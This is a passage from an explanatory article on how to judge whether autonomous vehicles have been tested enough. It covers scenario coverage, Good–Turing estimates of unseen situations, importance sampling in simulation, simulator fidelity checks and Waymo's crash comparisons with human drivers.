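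Li and colleagues want developers to design autopilots so that tests can cover them. The software should compute each step from the current state by the same rule, whatever manoeuvre led to that state. Braking at a constant rate meets this condition. If stopping distances and acceleration times also change steadily with speed, a tester can check a few speeds and infer the results for those in between. For the simple merging and crossing situations they studied, they could then calculate what share of the safe situations a set of tests covers.

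The remedy would make coverage meaningful, at least in those situations. It is hard to apply to end-to-end systems, because its authors find it hard to imagine how anyone could guarantee that such systems are rational by design. It also starts from known positions and speeds, so it would not have revealed that the software mistook the pedestrian for a shadow.

Li and colleagues also dismiss crash counts per mile as superficial, because a car can drive a long way without meeting a conflict. This is a good objection when the miles are driven to find faults, but a weaker one when they are used to estimate a failure rate, because a car in service will also drive long distances without conflict.

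### Knowing when to stop within one scenario

For a single logical scenario with a few parameters, testers can look for the point at which more runs add little. *Make Full Use of Testing Information* (2025) does this for a three-parameter scenario in which a vehicle cuts in ahead of the car. The method checks two indicators every 250 runs and stops when both meet their targets, which happened after 2,750 runs. A comparison at that point with a full grid of parameter values gave a score of 0.9, exactly the chosen threshold. One indicator had passed 0.9 several times earlier, when comparison with the grid still showed that the search was inadequate. A rule that used this indicator alone would have stopped too early, and in ordinary use testers would have no full grid to reveal the mistake.

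Deciding when enough scenarios have been tested is harder when an AI model generates them. These "world models" can produce video of a street that changes in response to the car, but the video may not show what the tester requested. *WM-Cov* (Cui, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes between the conditions that testers request, those that appear, and those that appear in valid runs. If a tester asks for a pedestrian at night in the rain and gets a sunny street with no pedestrians, the run does not count towards the requested condition. A crash caused by a simulator error does not count either.

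Cui and colleagues selected events from a pool of 1,219 produced by a traffic simulator, of which 690 were artefacts. When they selected 100 events for coverage alone, they got 17 valid failures and 58 artefacts or other invalid events. Their method, which also considers risk, realism and repetition, selected 99 valid failures and no artefacts, with almost the same coverage. Selecting for risk alone gave 100 valid failures but less than half the coverage, because the failures were so similar.

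Under their stopping rule, testers end a campaign when, within tolerances they choose, recent runs add almost no valid coverage, reveal almost no new kinds of failure, and leave little uncertainty about the failure probability. But a generator can stop producing new situations long before real streets do, so this rule is best for deciding when to change the request or the generator.

### How much is still unseen?

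Testers need data from real roads to decide whether their list of scenario types is complete. Hauer and colleagues treat this as the coupon collector's problem, which is to work out how many packets, each containing one picture card, a collector must open to have a given chance of owning every card. Each scenario on the road is like a packet, and its type is the card inside.

The testers first sort recorded scenarios into types and count how often each occurs. Then they add an imaginary type that they have not seen, give it a frequency, and scale the others down so that the total is still 100%. A computer repeatedly draws scenarios at random until it has seen every type, including the imaginary one, and records how many draws it needed. If the testers have already collected more real scenarios than this without meeting a new type, they may stop collecting. For a motorway with 15 known types,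 the results were:

| Frequency of the unseen type | Scenarios needed for 95% confidence | Scenarios needed for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,991 | 4,608 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,966 | 45,930 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 332,544 | 510,755 |

The figures for 95% confidence are close to those from the rule of three, applied to new types of situation instead of deaths. In a city example with very rare known types, the simulation gave a requirement of about 46,000 scenarios even when the unseen type had a frequency of 1 in 1,000, because the collector also had to find all the rare known types again.

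Even a frequency of 1 in 1,000 is not reassuring, because a car that meets ten scenarios per mile could encounter an unknown type every 100 miles. The guarantee also requires independent samples from the whole ODD, which driving up and down one ten-kilometre stretch of motorway would not provide. It depends on how the categories are defined, too. In one of the examples, researchers defined six types by hand and every recorded scenario was assigned to one of them, so no amount of driving could have revealed a seventh. Seeing a type once also doesn't show whether the car can handle it, a question Hauer and colleagues leave open.

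If new types keep appearing, the collector can never stop, but it is still possible to estimate how much remains. The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good developed from an idea attributed to Alan Turing, needs only two numbers. As *An interpretable Good–Turing restart criterion for k-means++* (2026) explains, the probability that the next observation is of a new type is approximately

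(number of types seen exactly once) / (number of observations)

To see why, suppose one of the observations had come last. Its type would have been new only if no other observation was of that type, so the share of observations that are the only one of their type estimates the chance that the next one will be of a new type.

Suppose a fleet has recorded 10,000 scenarios, and 20 types appear exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next scenario will be a new type is 20/10,000, or 0.2%. At ten scenarios per mile, the car would meet a new type about every 50 miles. If it failed in one in 1,000 of these new scenarios, they would add about two failures per million scenarios to the pfs. The Good–Turing method estimates how often new types appear, but not how often the car fails in them.

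The estimate can also mislead in small samples. With 100 scenarios and two types seen once each, it is 2%, but by chance there could easily have been no such types, making the estimate zero. The 2026 paper on a method for clustering data warns that a stopping rule based on this estimate alone may stop too early. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the idea from types that never appeared to those with too few examples for a machine-learning system to be reliable. This is closer to what a developer needs, because a single recorded example of a pedestrian in low sun is hardly more useful than none.

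### The heavy tail

Philip Koopman, a specialist in the safety of automated vehicles, argues in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* that rare situations matter most. Each is so unlikely that it probably never appeared in the training data, but there are so many that a car will keep meeting one or another. Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed.

Suppose there are 100,000 different hazards, and a car meets each one once in ten billion miles and always fails to handle it. Together they cause a failure every 100,000 miles. If the developer finds ten of them and makes the car handle those perfectly, the other 99,990 still cause a failure every 100,010 miles, so the failure rate has barely changed.

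Ten hazards that each occurred once in a million miles would also cause a failure every 100,000 miles, but repairing those ten would remove the whole problem. A developer therefore cannot tell from the present failure rate how much repairs will help, but can use the Good–Turing estimate to find out. After 100 million miles, a fleet would have had about 1,000 failures with either set of hazards. Ten common hazards would each have appeared about 100 times. With 100,000 rare ones, nearly every failure would be the first of its kind, and repairing everything seen so far would reduce the failure rate by only about 1%. Halving the rate would take about seven billion miles of driving.

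The argument assumes that each hazard needs its own repair, but several hazards may share one fault. A car may fail to see a pedestrian behind a pushchair, a cyclist in a dark coat and a child in front of a hedge because its perception software needs more contrast than low sun provides. In the first example from Zhao and colleagues, one perception fault is likewise spread over many logical scenarios. If the 100,000 hazards came from only 100 faults, with 1,000 hazards each, every fault would cause a failure about once in ten million miles. A fleet that drove 100 million miles would probably find all 100 faults, and repairing ten would reduce the failure rate by 10%.

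Only evidence can settle how many faults lie behind the hazards. Adams's finding is a reason for caution, because it was about faults rather than situations, and most of those faults were extremely rare. A neural network differs from conventional software in that adding more examples of low sun to the training data may improve its handling of many situations at once, though it may also worsen its handling of others. Developers can check how general a repair is by testing it on situations of the same kind that they did not use to make it. They can also sort failures by cause and apply the Good–Turing estimate to the causes. If most causes have appeared only once, the distribution of causes has a heavy tail, and many more repairs may be needed.

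### How companies decide

Two studies from 2026 describe how companies handle these questions. For *In the Driver's Seat*, Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine practitioners at nine companies in six countries for about an hour each. The researchers recruited seven of them through their own contacts, so the sample may not represent the industry.

The interviewees used no single rule for deciding when to stop testing. They checked results against requirements, coverage targets and certification tests. Two looked for a point where more driving data brought no surprises, and one of them described releasing software in stages, each with its own mileage target. Two said they relied partly on engineering experience when it was unclear whether they had tested enough. Two others said time and resources influenced how much they tested. The interviewees knew how to add scenarios to their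 collections, but none reported an established method for deciding when coverage or realism was sufficient.

For *From Research to Practice* (2026), Song, Nouri and colleagues worked with 21 practitioners at one established car maker. Four of them proposed 12 open questions about testing, half of which concerned completeness. Five practitioners then rated the questions from 1 to 5. The two highest-rated questions, at 4.4 each, were how a system's architecture should affect testing and how to argue that the testing of an end-to-end system is complete. The researchers searched for answers and selected 17 of 1,389 papers. Sixteen were about generating critical scenarios, and only one addressed completeness.

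The practitioners found many of the methods for generating scenarios useful. They had seen clothing colours cause perception software to miss pedestrians, so they were interested in a method that searches for clothing patterns that cause such errors. They doubted that some other generated scenarios could occur on a real road. The one paper on completeness proposed learning from real driving how scenario parameters vary together, then generating plausible variations. The practitioners liked this too, but it didn't give them a way to set a coverage target, know how much coverage was achievable, or relate coverage to safety.

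This imbalance in research is understandable. Researchers can show that a new method for finding failures works by using it to find some. It is harder to show that a method can correctly decide when testing is complete, because that decision depends on situations nobody has seen.

Zhao and colleagues think the stopping rule should depend on how much residual risk assessors will accept. But if testers draw scenarios at random from the operational profile, counting scenarios instead of miles doesn't reduce the amount of testing needed. At ten scenarios per mile, the RAND report's 275 million miles without a death become 2.75 billion scenarios without one. To run fewer tests, testers would have to include dangerous scenarios more often than they occur on real roads and correct the result for this, which requires knowing how often each one occurs there.

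## Can simulation supply the missing miles?

A data centre running 10,000 simulations at once, each in real time at 25 miles per hour, would cover Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles in about 46 days. Waymo (2026) reported in *The Waymo World Model* that its system drives billions of miles in virtual worlds, many times more than its fleet has covered on real roads. Virtual miles are cheap and hurt nobody, but they are evidence of the crash rate on the road only if the system fails about as often in the simulator as it would there.

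### What each kind of simulation exercises

The simplest kind is replay. Developers record sensor data on a real drive and feed it to a new version of the software, a practice Betschinske and colleagues describe as common in the industry. Because the input is real, replay is a good way to check whether new perception software detects a pedestrian the old version missed. But the recording doesn't change in response to what the new software does. If the software brakes two seconds earlier than the recorded car did, the images still show the view from the recorded car's position, and the car behind still follows its recorded path, even if that takes it through the braking vehicle.

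Recordings also lose value when the hardware changes, because a sensor's resolution and mounting position affect what the software detects. Betschinske and colleagues found a 2021 press release about a product that converts old recordings into what new sensors would have recorded, but no published details of how it works.

In an interactive traffic model, simulated drivers and pedestrians follow rules or learned patterns of behaviour, and slow down or swerve in response to the car. The planning software often receives a list of objects with their exact positions, so the car's perception software isn't tested. Such a test can reveal that the car merges too aggressively, but not that it mistakes a pedestrian in low sun for a shadow, because the list already identifies the pedestrian.

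Sensor simulation also tests perception. A program computes the camera images and lidar returns that a virtual scene would produce, and the result depends on how well the program reproduces glare, wet asphalt or dark cloth. Some developers build the scene from recordings of a real street. Waymo points out that these reconstructions break down visually when the simulated car strays too far from the recorded route, because no camera captured the views from there.

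The newest kind of simulator is the learned world model, in which a neural network generates the images as the car drives. Waymo introduced one in February 2026. It builds on Genie 3, a general-purpose world model from Google DeepMind, which Waymo trained further to produce lidar data as well as camera images. Engineers can change the car's route, rearrange the road and its users, or describe a scene in words. They can ask, for example, whether the car could safely have gone ahead when it actually yielded. Waymo's demonstrations include a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac and an elephant.

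TTNews quoted a Waymo spokeswoman as saying that developers' own road data limit traditional simulators. A world model can go beyond those data, but only by extrapolating. For example, no Waymo car has recorded enough encounters with elephants to check whether the generated lidar returns are right. The company's announcement includes demonstrations but no measurement of how closely the car's behaviour in generated scenes matches its behaviour on the road.

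| Kind of simulation | Parts of the system it exercises | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of recorded drives | Perception, and planning as long as the car stays close to the recorded route | Other road users do not react |
| Interactive traffic model | Prediction and planning | Often skips perception |
| Sensor simulation | Perception, prediction and planning | Approximates light, materials and weather |
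| Learned world model | Perception, prediction and planning | May generate things that could not happen |

Engineers can also replace parts of the simulation with real equipment. They may connect the vehicle's actual computer to simulated sensors, or drive a real car on an empty track among virtual traffic. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, therefore record separately whether the road, the other road users, the sensing, the localisation, the vehicle's movement and its computer are real or simulated. The usual labels, such as "hardware-in-the-loop", do not fully specify which of these are real.

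Song and colleagues interviewed one engineer who said that a neural network may behave differently after developers convert and compress it to fit the vehicle's hardware. A simulation that uses the original network therefore tests slightly different software from the version in the car.

### Making rare failures common

Even a fast simulator wastes most of its time if it draws scenarios from the operational profile. If the system fails once in a million scenarios, estimating that rate to within 20% at 95% confidence takes about 96 failures, as in the RAND calculation, or about 96 million runs.

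Importance sampling reduces this number. The tester draws scenarios from a different distribution, which makes failures more common, and then gives each failure less weight to compensate. Let P(x) be the probability of scenario x in real driving and q(x) its probability under the tester's sampler. Each failure counts as P(x)/q(x) instead of 1, and the estimated failure rate is

θ ≈ (sum of P(x)/q(x) over the runs that failed) / N

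where N is the total number of runs. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) recommends the technique for systems that cannot avoid failure altogether, where the useful question is how often they fail.

Suppose the system fails whenever, and only when, a pedestrian crosses in low sun under certain conditions. The sampler produces those conditions in a tenth of its runs, which is 100,000 times as often as they occur on the road, so each failure counts as 1/100,000 of a failure. In N runs, the tester expects 0.1N failures, with a standard deviation of √(N × 0.1 × 0.9), or 0.3√N, which is 3/√N as a fraction of the expected number. For 20% precision, 1.96 × 3/√N must equal 0.2, so the tester needs about 864 runs, compared with 96 million without the sampler. The expected 86.4 failures give an estimated failure rate of 86.4 × 0.00001 / 864, or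 one in a million, which is the correct rate.

The weights have to be right. If the tester believes these crossings are half as common as they really are, the estimate will be half the true rate, and extra runs won't correct it.

An incomplete sampler is harder to notice. Suppose the system also fails once per million scenarios when a cyclist comes out from behind a bus in heavy rain, and the sampler never produces that situation. The true failure rate is two per million, but the tester still gets an estimate of one per million, with an interval from 0.8 to 1.2. The interval reflects only the variation among the runs that took place, so the results give no sign that half of the failures are missing. Running the sampler for longer would narrow the interval around the wrong number.

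The estimate is unbiased if the sampler gives some chance to every scenario in which the system could fail. A cautious tester might therefore draw a tenth of the runs from ordinary driving. The cyclist failure then appears once in ten million runs and has a weight of 10. In a campaign of 864 runs, the chance of seeing it is about one in 11,600. If it does appear, the estimate rises to about 11,600 per million. The estimate is correct when averaged over all possible campaigns, but it is half the true rate in nearly every one of them.

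Arief, Cen and colleagues (2022) warn of this kind of "dangerous underestimation" in *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* and call it extremely hard to detect. Samplers that learn from examples are particularly prone to it because they need many known failures to learn where failures occur. A sampler trained on low-sun crossings, for example, will be good at producing more of them but may miss other kinds of failure.

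### Teaching the traffic to be dangerous

Arief and colleagues used a neural network to find an efficient sampler, and needed 43 times fewer samples than plain sampling to reach 10% precision. The landmark study of whole drives in traffic appeared in *Nature* a year later. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained simulated drivers to challenge the car under test while tracking how unlikely the drivers' behaviour was.

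A drive consists of many decisions by different vehicles, and its weight is the product of the weights of those decisions. If a sampler altered every decision, these products would vary so much that the estimate would be useless. Feng and colleagues therefore altered very few. Every tenth of a second, they use a formula to estimate whether a crash could soon follow. If it could, a neural network sets the probability that the most threatening vehicle makes a dangerous move, such as cutting in. Otherwise, all vehicles behave as they do in data from real traffic.

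Suppose a driver in that position would naturally cut in one time in 1,000, and the network raises this to one time in two. If the driver cuts in, the weight of the drive is multiplied by 0.001/0.5, or 0.002. If not, it is multiplied by 0.999/0.5, or about 2. The weight stays the same at moments when the network does not alter the driver's natural behaviour.

The network learned by reinforcement learning, which means trial and error guided by a reward. Crashes are so rare that ordinary training got nowhere. Feng and colleagues removed the moments in which no crash was near, more than 99% of the total, and trained only on the rest. They then counted how many tests it took to estimate the crash rate to within 30%:

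| Test | With natural traffic | With trained traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane motorway, 400 metres | 190 million | 91,000 |
| Simulated three-lane motorway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 |
| Simulated roundabout in Germany | 8.9 million | 3,800 |
| Real car on a motorway test track | 25 million | 156 |
| Real car on an urban test track | 21 million | 117 |

For the last two rows, a Lincoln saloon drove around real tracks in Michigan using Autoware, an open-source driving system, while a computer supplied virtual traffic. It is feasible to run 156 tests on a track, but not 25 million.

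The first row also shows how uneven weights increase the number of tests needed. The trained traffic raised the crash rate from about one in 6.3 million tests to one in 312. If every crash had carried the same weight, about 9,300 tests would have been enough. The actual number was ten times higher because some crashes counted for much more than others.

In one version of the training, the crash rate rose steadily as the network learned. This looked like progress, but tests with the resulting traffic gave too low an estimate of how often the car would crash. Feng and colleagues could recognise the error because they had also run about 234 million tests with natural traffic. A developer who used the method to avoid running those tests would have no such results to compare against.

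Feng and colleagues call their final method unbiased, meaning that it gives the same answer on average as their simulated natural traffic. They argue that this traffic represents the real world because it comes entirely from driving data. The simulation may be a fair approximation for cut-ins and sudden braking. But they varied only the road layout and the movements of other vehicles, not the weather or the light, so the method as tested could not have found the fault with pedestrians in low sun. Even in the track tests, the virtual cars reflected no light into the sensors.

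Later work has focused on long drives and on failures of several kinds. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, argue that existing samplers do not scale to long sequences of decisions. Their sampler chooses each disturbance based on the current situation, and it estimated failure probability more accurately than the alternatives on four test systems. *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2024) uses a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators, to produce whole sequences of events that end in failure. On five test problems, it produced more varied failures than earlier methods did.

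*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) directly addresses the missing-region problem, noting that common search methods usually explore only a limited part of the space of failures. It maps the failures within a defined set of starting conditions, so that testers can judge what share of them a search has found, and it gives an error bound that holds for a finite number of samples. A developer could have more confidence in such a result, but it would still be about the modelled world.

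### Sampling error and simulator bias

Zhao and colleagues break down the difference between a failure rate estimated in simulation and one estimated on the road:

difference = error from the limited number of simulated runs + simulator bias + error from the limited number of road tests

Simulator bias is the difference between the true failure rate in the simulator and the true rate on the road. More simulated runs reduce the first term and more driving reduces the third, but only a better simulator reduces the bias.

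Zhao and colleagues propose a test for simulators called Risk Estimation Fidelity (REF). A simulator passes if its estimate of a car's risk differs from the estimate from road driving by less than a chosen tolerance, with at least a chosen probability. Their illustration uses invented figures, with a tolerance of two percentage points and a required probability of 95%. A car has near misses in 17 of 500 road scenarios (3.4%) and 45 of 2,000 comparable simulated scenarios (2.25%), a gap of 1.15 points.

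The road estimate has a standard error of 0.81 points, and the simulated estimate one of 0.33. Combining them as √(0.81² + 0.33²) gives a standard error of 0.88 for the gap. On a normal distribution centred on 1.15 with this spread, the probability of a gap below two points in either direction is about 83%, and the simulator fails. The example continues with more runs and then with an improved simulator:

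| Simulation | Near misses | Rate | Probability that the gap is under two points |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt | 45 in 2,000 | 2.25% | 83% |
| Twice as many runs | 102 in 4,000 | 2.55% | 91% |
| Improved simulator | 58 in 2,000 | 2.9% | just over 95% |

The second row makes extra runs look more useful than they are. Most of the gain comes from the simulated rate happening to rise to 2.55%. If it had stayed at 2.25%, doubling the runs would have raised the probability only to 84%, and infinitely many runs only to 85%. The 500 road scenarios cause about 86% of the combined variance, so the tester would learn more from further driving.

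In the example, the simulator passes the test and then produces 1,415 near misses in 50,000 scenarios, an estimated rate of 2.83% (95% interval 2.69% to 2.98%). This narrow interval describes only the simulator. The 500 road scenarios alone are compatible with a rate anywhere from about 1.8% to 5.0%. The test also allowed the simulated and road rates to differ by up to two percentage points, which is large when the rate itself is about 3%. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that relative error often matters more in real safety cases.

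### Why the check fails for rare crashes

Near misses in this example are common enough to count. Now suppose that the car crashes once in 10,000 road scenarios, or once every 1,000 miles at ten scenarios per mile, and that the simulator leaves out whatever causes these crashes. There is a 95% chance of seeing no crash in 500 road scenarios, and the simulator shows none either. If none occurs on the road, both estimates are zero and the formula gives each a standard error of zero. The simulator then passes at any tolerance, even though the car is extremely dangerous.

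The normal approximation fails here, as Zhao and colleagues warn, but a better formula would not make up for so small a sample. By the rule of three, 500 road scenarios without a crash show only that the crash rate is below 0.6%. Confirming a simulator by statistics alone requires the driving it was supposed to replace. To check a simulated crash rate of one per million scenarios to within 20%, testers would have to see about 96 crashes on the road. At ten scenarios per mile, that would take 9.6 million miles of driving, and checking a rate of deaths would take billions.

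A simulator can also match the real number of near misses for the wrong reasons. Suppose that, in every 1,000 road scenarios, a car has ten near misses because of low sun and ten because it reacts late when others cut in. The simulator has no glare but makes other drivers too aggressive, so it also shows 20 near misses, all from cut-ins. If the developer then fixes the late reaction, the simulator shows no near misses, while the real car still has ten. A simulator that matches the real total for one version of the software may therefore not match it for the next.

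Zhao and colleagues accept that trust in a simulator has to come partly from sources other than the REF test, such as the quality of its physical models and of its development. Failing the test is good evidence that something is wrong with the simulator or the road sample, but passing it is much weaker evidence that the simulator is sound. They would like to develop a Bayesian version of the test that supports a statement such as "with 95% probability, the system fails no more often on the road than in the simulator". Assessors could then treat simulated results like the record of an earlier software version, using the formulas for a system that is probably "no worse" than another. This would have the same weaknesses as that approach, since a long record without failures in the simulator might only mean that the simulator is too easy.

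### False alarms and false confidence

A simulator can miss a failure that occurs in reality, which Lambertenghi and colleagues call false confidence, or show a failure that does not occur in reality, which they call a false alarm. A false alarm wastes engineers' time, while false confidence can put an unsafe car on the road. The REF test treats both errors alike, and Zhao and colleagues list this among the things to improve.

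Test results can differ even between simulators. In *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025) ran the same lane-keeping software on the same 70-metre road with three bends in three widely used simulators. The car stayed in its lane in one and left it in the other two. When they searched for failures in a single simulator, on average only 47% of the failures they found also occurred in the others. Their method runs every test in two simulators during the search and favours tests whose results agree, which raised the share to 70%.

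These were driver-assistance systems that only keep a car in its lane, so the percentages may not apply to robotaxis. Simulators can also all give the same wrong result. If none of the three models glare, none will show a failure caused by low sun. And if only one models wet tyres properly, a search that favours agreement will tend to pass over the failures that only this simulator can show. The method is therefore better at avoiding false alarms than at preventing real faults from being missed.

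Generated traffic can produce many false alarms. Cui and colleagues examined 1,219 simulated events, made up of 230 collisions and 989 cases of hard braking. Of these, 230 were valid failures of the driving system, 299 were plausible dangerous situations, and the rest, more than half, were artefacts. The matching figures of 230 suggest that the collisions were the valid failures. All the artefacts would then be hard-braking cases, and would make up 70% of them. A developer who counted every hard stop as a fault would therefore mostly be investigating simulator errors, such as emergency stops caused by gaps in the digital map.

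Cui and colleagues also used a world model to try to generate 360 short drives under conditions such as fog at dawn or rain at night. Of these, 304 runs were complete and 56 were partial. The completion rate was 97% for five-second runs but only 72% for 7.5-second runs. In one group of 15 longer runs, the generator produced output but the driving software never responded, so the absence of a crash there is not evidence of safety. Waymo also says longer simulations are harder to compute and keep stable, and has built a more efficient version of its model for them.

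Direct comparisons between simulation and the physical world are hard to interpret. In their survey of 235 studies, Lambertenghi and colleagues cite evidence that failures found in simulation only partly carry over to physical vehicles. Nearly all the studies report some measurement or validation, but a study may compare the look of camera images, the accuracy of a tyre model or the behaviour of the whole car, and only 61 report more than one type of measure. Even those 61 do not establish which differences change a test from a pass to a fail, so it is unclear whether making images more realistic matters a great deal to perception software or hardly at all.

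The practitioners whom Song and colleagues interviewed judge a simulator by what it is used to test. A simple one may be adequate for testing how the car plans a lane change but useless for testing perception. They considered perception especially difficult because shadows, reflections and the quirks of real sensors take a lot of work to reproduce. Their companies still need physical tests wherever such effects matter.

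### Replacing some of the miles

If simulation cannot replace road driving altogether, it may still replace part of it. In their 2025 review, Betschinske and colleagues describe a way of splitting the problem that ISO 21448 has adopted. Many failures need a trigger, such as a pedestrian in the road, so

failures per mile = triggers per mile × probability of failure per trigger

Testers can measure the first factor in ordinary driving and the second in staged or simulated encounters. Suppose they want to show, with 95% confidence, that the car fails to brake for a pedestrian in low sun less than once in ten million miles. Driving alone would take about 30 million miles without such a failure. Instead, they can show with 97.5% confidence that the car encounters a pedestrian in low sun at most once per 1,000 miles. To meet the target, the car must then fail in at most one in 10,000 of these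 encounters. Showing this with 97.5% confidence takes about 36,900 encounters without a failure. Together, the two results give at least 95% confidence.

That is a huge saving, but the encounters must resemble those on real roads in clothing, speed, traffic and light. On a track, a team that managed 40 crossings each evening while the sun was low would need about two and a half years. In simulation it could finish in a day, but the answer would depend on how well the simulator reproduced low sun, which practitioners find one of the hardest effects to simulate. The calculation covers only one trigger. A complete estimate requires repeating it for every relevant type of scenario and adding up the results. Any type that testers leave out adds nothing to the total, like the failure region that the sampler missed.

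Another approach estimates collision rates from close calls. Betschinske and colleagues report that researchers have applied extreme value analysis, which is also used to estimate the risk of rare floods, to measures of danger in ordinary driving data. The predicted collision rates were consistent with traffic statistics, and the method needed far less driving than counting collisions would. But the results depended heavily on the choice of danger measure. The method also assumes that collisions are extreme cases of the same process that produces close calls. This is plausible for a car that sometimes follows too closely, but less so for one that brakes perfectly whenever it detects a pedestrian but fails to detect one and doesn't brake at all.

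Testers could also apply importance sampling to real driving by choosing difficult routes and weighting the results. Betschinske and colleagues found no published study that had worked out how many miles this would save. One obstacle is that routes differ in many features, and the weights would have to account for all of them.

The best data for checking a simulator come after release, and Zhao and colleagues want developers to keep checking against those data as they arrive. At 2013 rates for human drivers, 200 million miles would include about 154 reported injuries and two deaths. A fleet's record over that distance could show whether a simulator predicts roughly the right injury rate, if the software had not changed too much along the way. Two deaths would be too few to check the predicted death rate.

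## What has driving without a human shown so far?

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver: 92.1 million in Phoenix, 82.4 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67.1 million in Los Angeles, 21.1 million in Austin and 8.6 million in Atlanta. Waymo compares the crashes on these miles with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. It publishes the percentage reductions and the differences, from which the approximate counts follow:

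| Crashes with | Human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A serious injury or a death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| An injured pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| An injured cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| An injured motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |

Waymo counts any crash involving contact with its vehicle, whoever caused it, unless the vehicle was legally parked. In absolute numbers, the largest reduction is in crashes between vehicles at intersections, with 15 injury crashes instead of 404. The reduction is much smaller for front-to-rear crashes, with 88 instead of 169, and these now make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes.

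### How Waymo builds the benchmark

The human benchmark comes from police crash records and mileage data for the counties where Waymo operates. Waymo includes only passenger vehicles and excludes freeways. It counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes because, when two human drivers collide, the mileage total includes both cars' miles. In 2022, American police recorded 1.9 crashes but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles.

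The next step adjusts for location. Suppose human drivers do 20% of their driving downtown, where there are four injury crashes per million miles, and 80% in suburbs, where there is one. The city average is 1.6. A robotaxi fleet that does half its driving downtown should be compared with a benchmark of 2.5, because human drivers on the same routes would crash that often. Waymo does this calculation using map cells of about half a square mile. In release notes for its data, Waymo (2025) reports that the adjustment raised the injury benchmark by 29% and the airbag benchmark by 18% in the data up to July 2024.

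Finally, Waymo corrects for crashes that nobody reported to the police. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so Waymo divides the police count by 0.68. It doesn't correct the counts of crashes with airbag deployments or serious injuries, so those two benchmarks are probably slightly too low.

These choices account for only part of the reduction in injury crashes. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%. Also removing the location adjustment, at its 2024 size, would lower it to about 66%.

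The benchmark does not account for the time of day. Crash rates are higher late at night, but the public mileage data are annual averages, so they don't show how much people drive at each hour. None of the five areas gets much snow, so the comparison does not measure driving in snow.

### Three serious crashes instead of 58

The 95% reduction in serious crashes is based on three crashes, two in San Francisco and one in Phoenix. An exact Poisson interval, which accounts for chance in so small a count, runs from 0.62 to 8.77 crashes over this distance. If the true average were 0.62, there would be only a 2.5% chance of seeing three or more crashes, and if it were 8.77, only a 2.5% chance of seeing three or fewer. The human benchmark is 58 crashes over the same distance, so the interval is between 1% and 15% of the human rate, a reduction of 85% to 99%. It would include the human rate only if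 the benchmark were more than six times too high.

The count can still change. Waymo includes a crash only if the police report records an incapacitating injury or a death, and it marks the case as unknown until it obtains that report. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces the company's account of a collision in Scottsdale, near Phoenix, in June 2026. An SUV ran into the back of a Waymo waiting at a red light, and an ambulance took the SUV's driver to hospital with serious injuries. This crash is probably not among the three counted, since the one counted in Phoenix is presumably a fatal crash from 2025.

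At least four more crashes with apparently serious injuries followed in the five areas between July and November, and in each one another driver ran into a robotaxi. In Los Angeles, a car hit a woman pushing a cart across the street, then swerved into the opposite lane and hit a Waymo, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Woman critically injured in 2-car crash involving Waymo vehicle in Southern California* (2026). The Machine Record lists the other three. In September, an SUV in Los Angeles crossed an intersection on the wrong side of the road and hit a Waymo head-on. In October, a speeding car in Atlanta hit another vehicle and then a stationary Waymo. The fourth crash, in Phoenix, is listed as *A four-vehicle crash involving two Waymo robotaxis stopped at an intersection*.

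If the fleet kept up its spring pace, it drove about 85 million miles in those five months. Human drivers would have had around 18 serious crashes over that distance. If the police reports confirm all five new cases, the fleet's total would be eight serious crashes, compared with about 76 for human drivers, a reduction of 89% (interval 79% to 95%). A few new cases can therefore change the earlier estimate of a 95% reduction, but serious crashes would still be much rarer than with human drivers.

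### A second count, by hand

The main independent check is the July 2026 study by Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American non-profit organisation. It covers about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. Their figure of 68% fewer police-reportable crashes depends on how they judged the companies' accounts of crashes. A judgement stood if at least two of the three researchers agreed, and they discussed the remaining cases.

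Of the crashes the researchers examined, 372 involved driverless Waymo cars. They judged that a reasonable person would have reported 25 of these and might have reported another 39. Together, these 64 crashes give a rate of 1.28 per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers. If only the 25 clear cases were counted, Waymo's rate would be 88% lower than the human rate. If all 372 were counted, most of them trivial, it would be 83% higher. Deciding which crashes to count therefore matters far more here than in Waymo's own comparison, which is based on airbag deployments and injuries.

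Teoh and colleagues checked their judgements against signs of police involvement in the reports. They found such signs in 68% of the clear cases, 42% of the doubtful ones and 16% of those they had rejected. This supports their ranking and suggests that including every doubtful case made Waymo look somewhat worse than it was.

The results vary widely by city. In San Francisco, Waymo had 25 crashes over 16 million miles, 35% fewer than human drivers would have had, with an exact interval of 4% to 58% fewer. In Austin, it had two crashes over 555,000 miles, where human drivers would have had 1.9. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports this as a rate 4% higher. With only two crashes, the true rate could be anywhere from 87% lower to almost four times as high, so the Austin figure doesn't show whether Waymo crashes more or less often than human drivers. By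 June 2026, Waymo had driven 38 times that distance in Austin, with 84% fewer injury crashes than its benchmark.

### Why the two comparisons disagree

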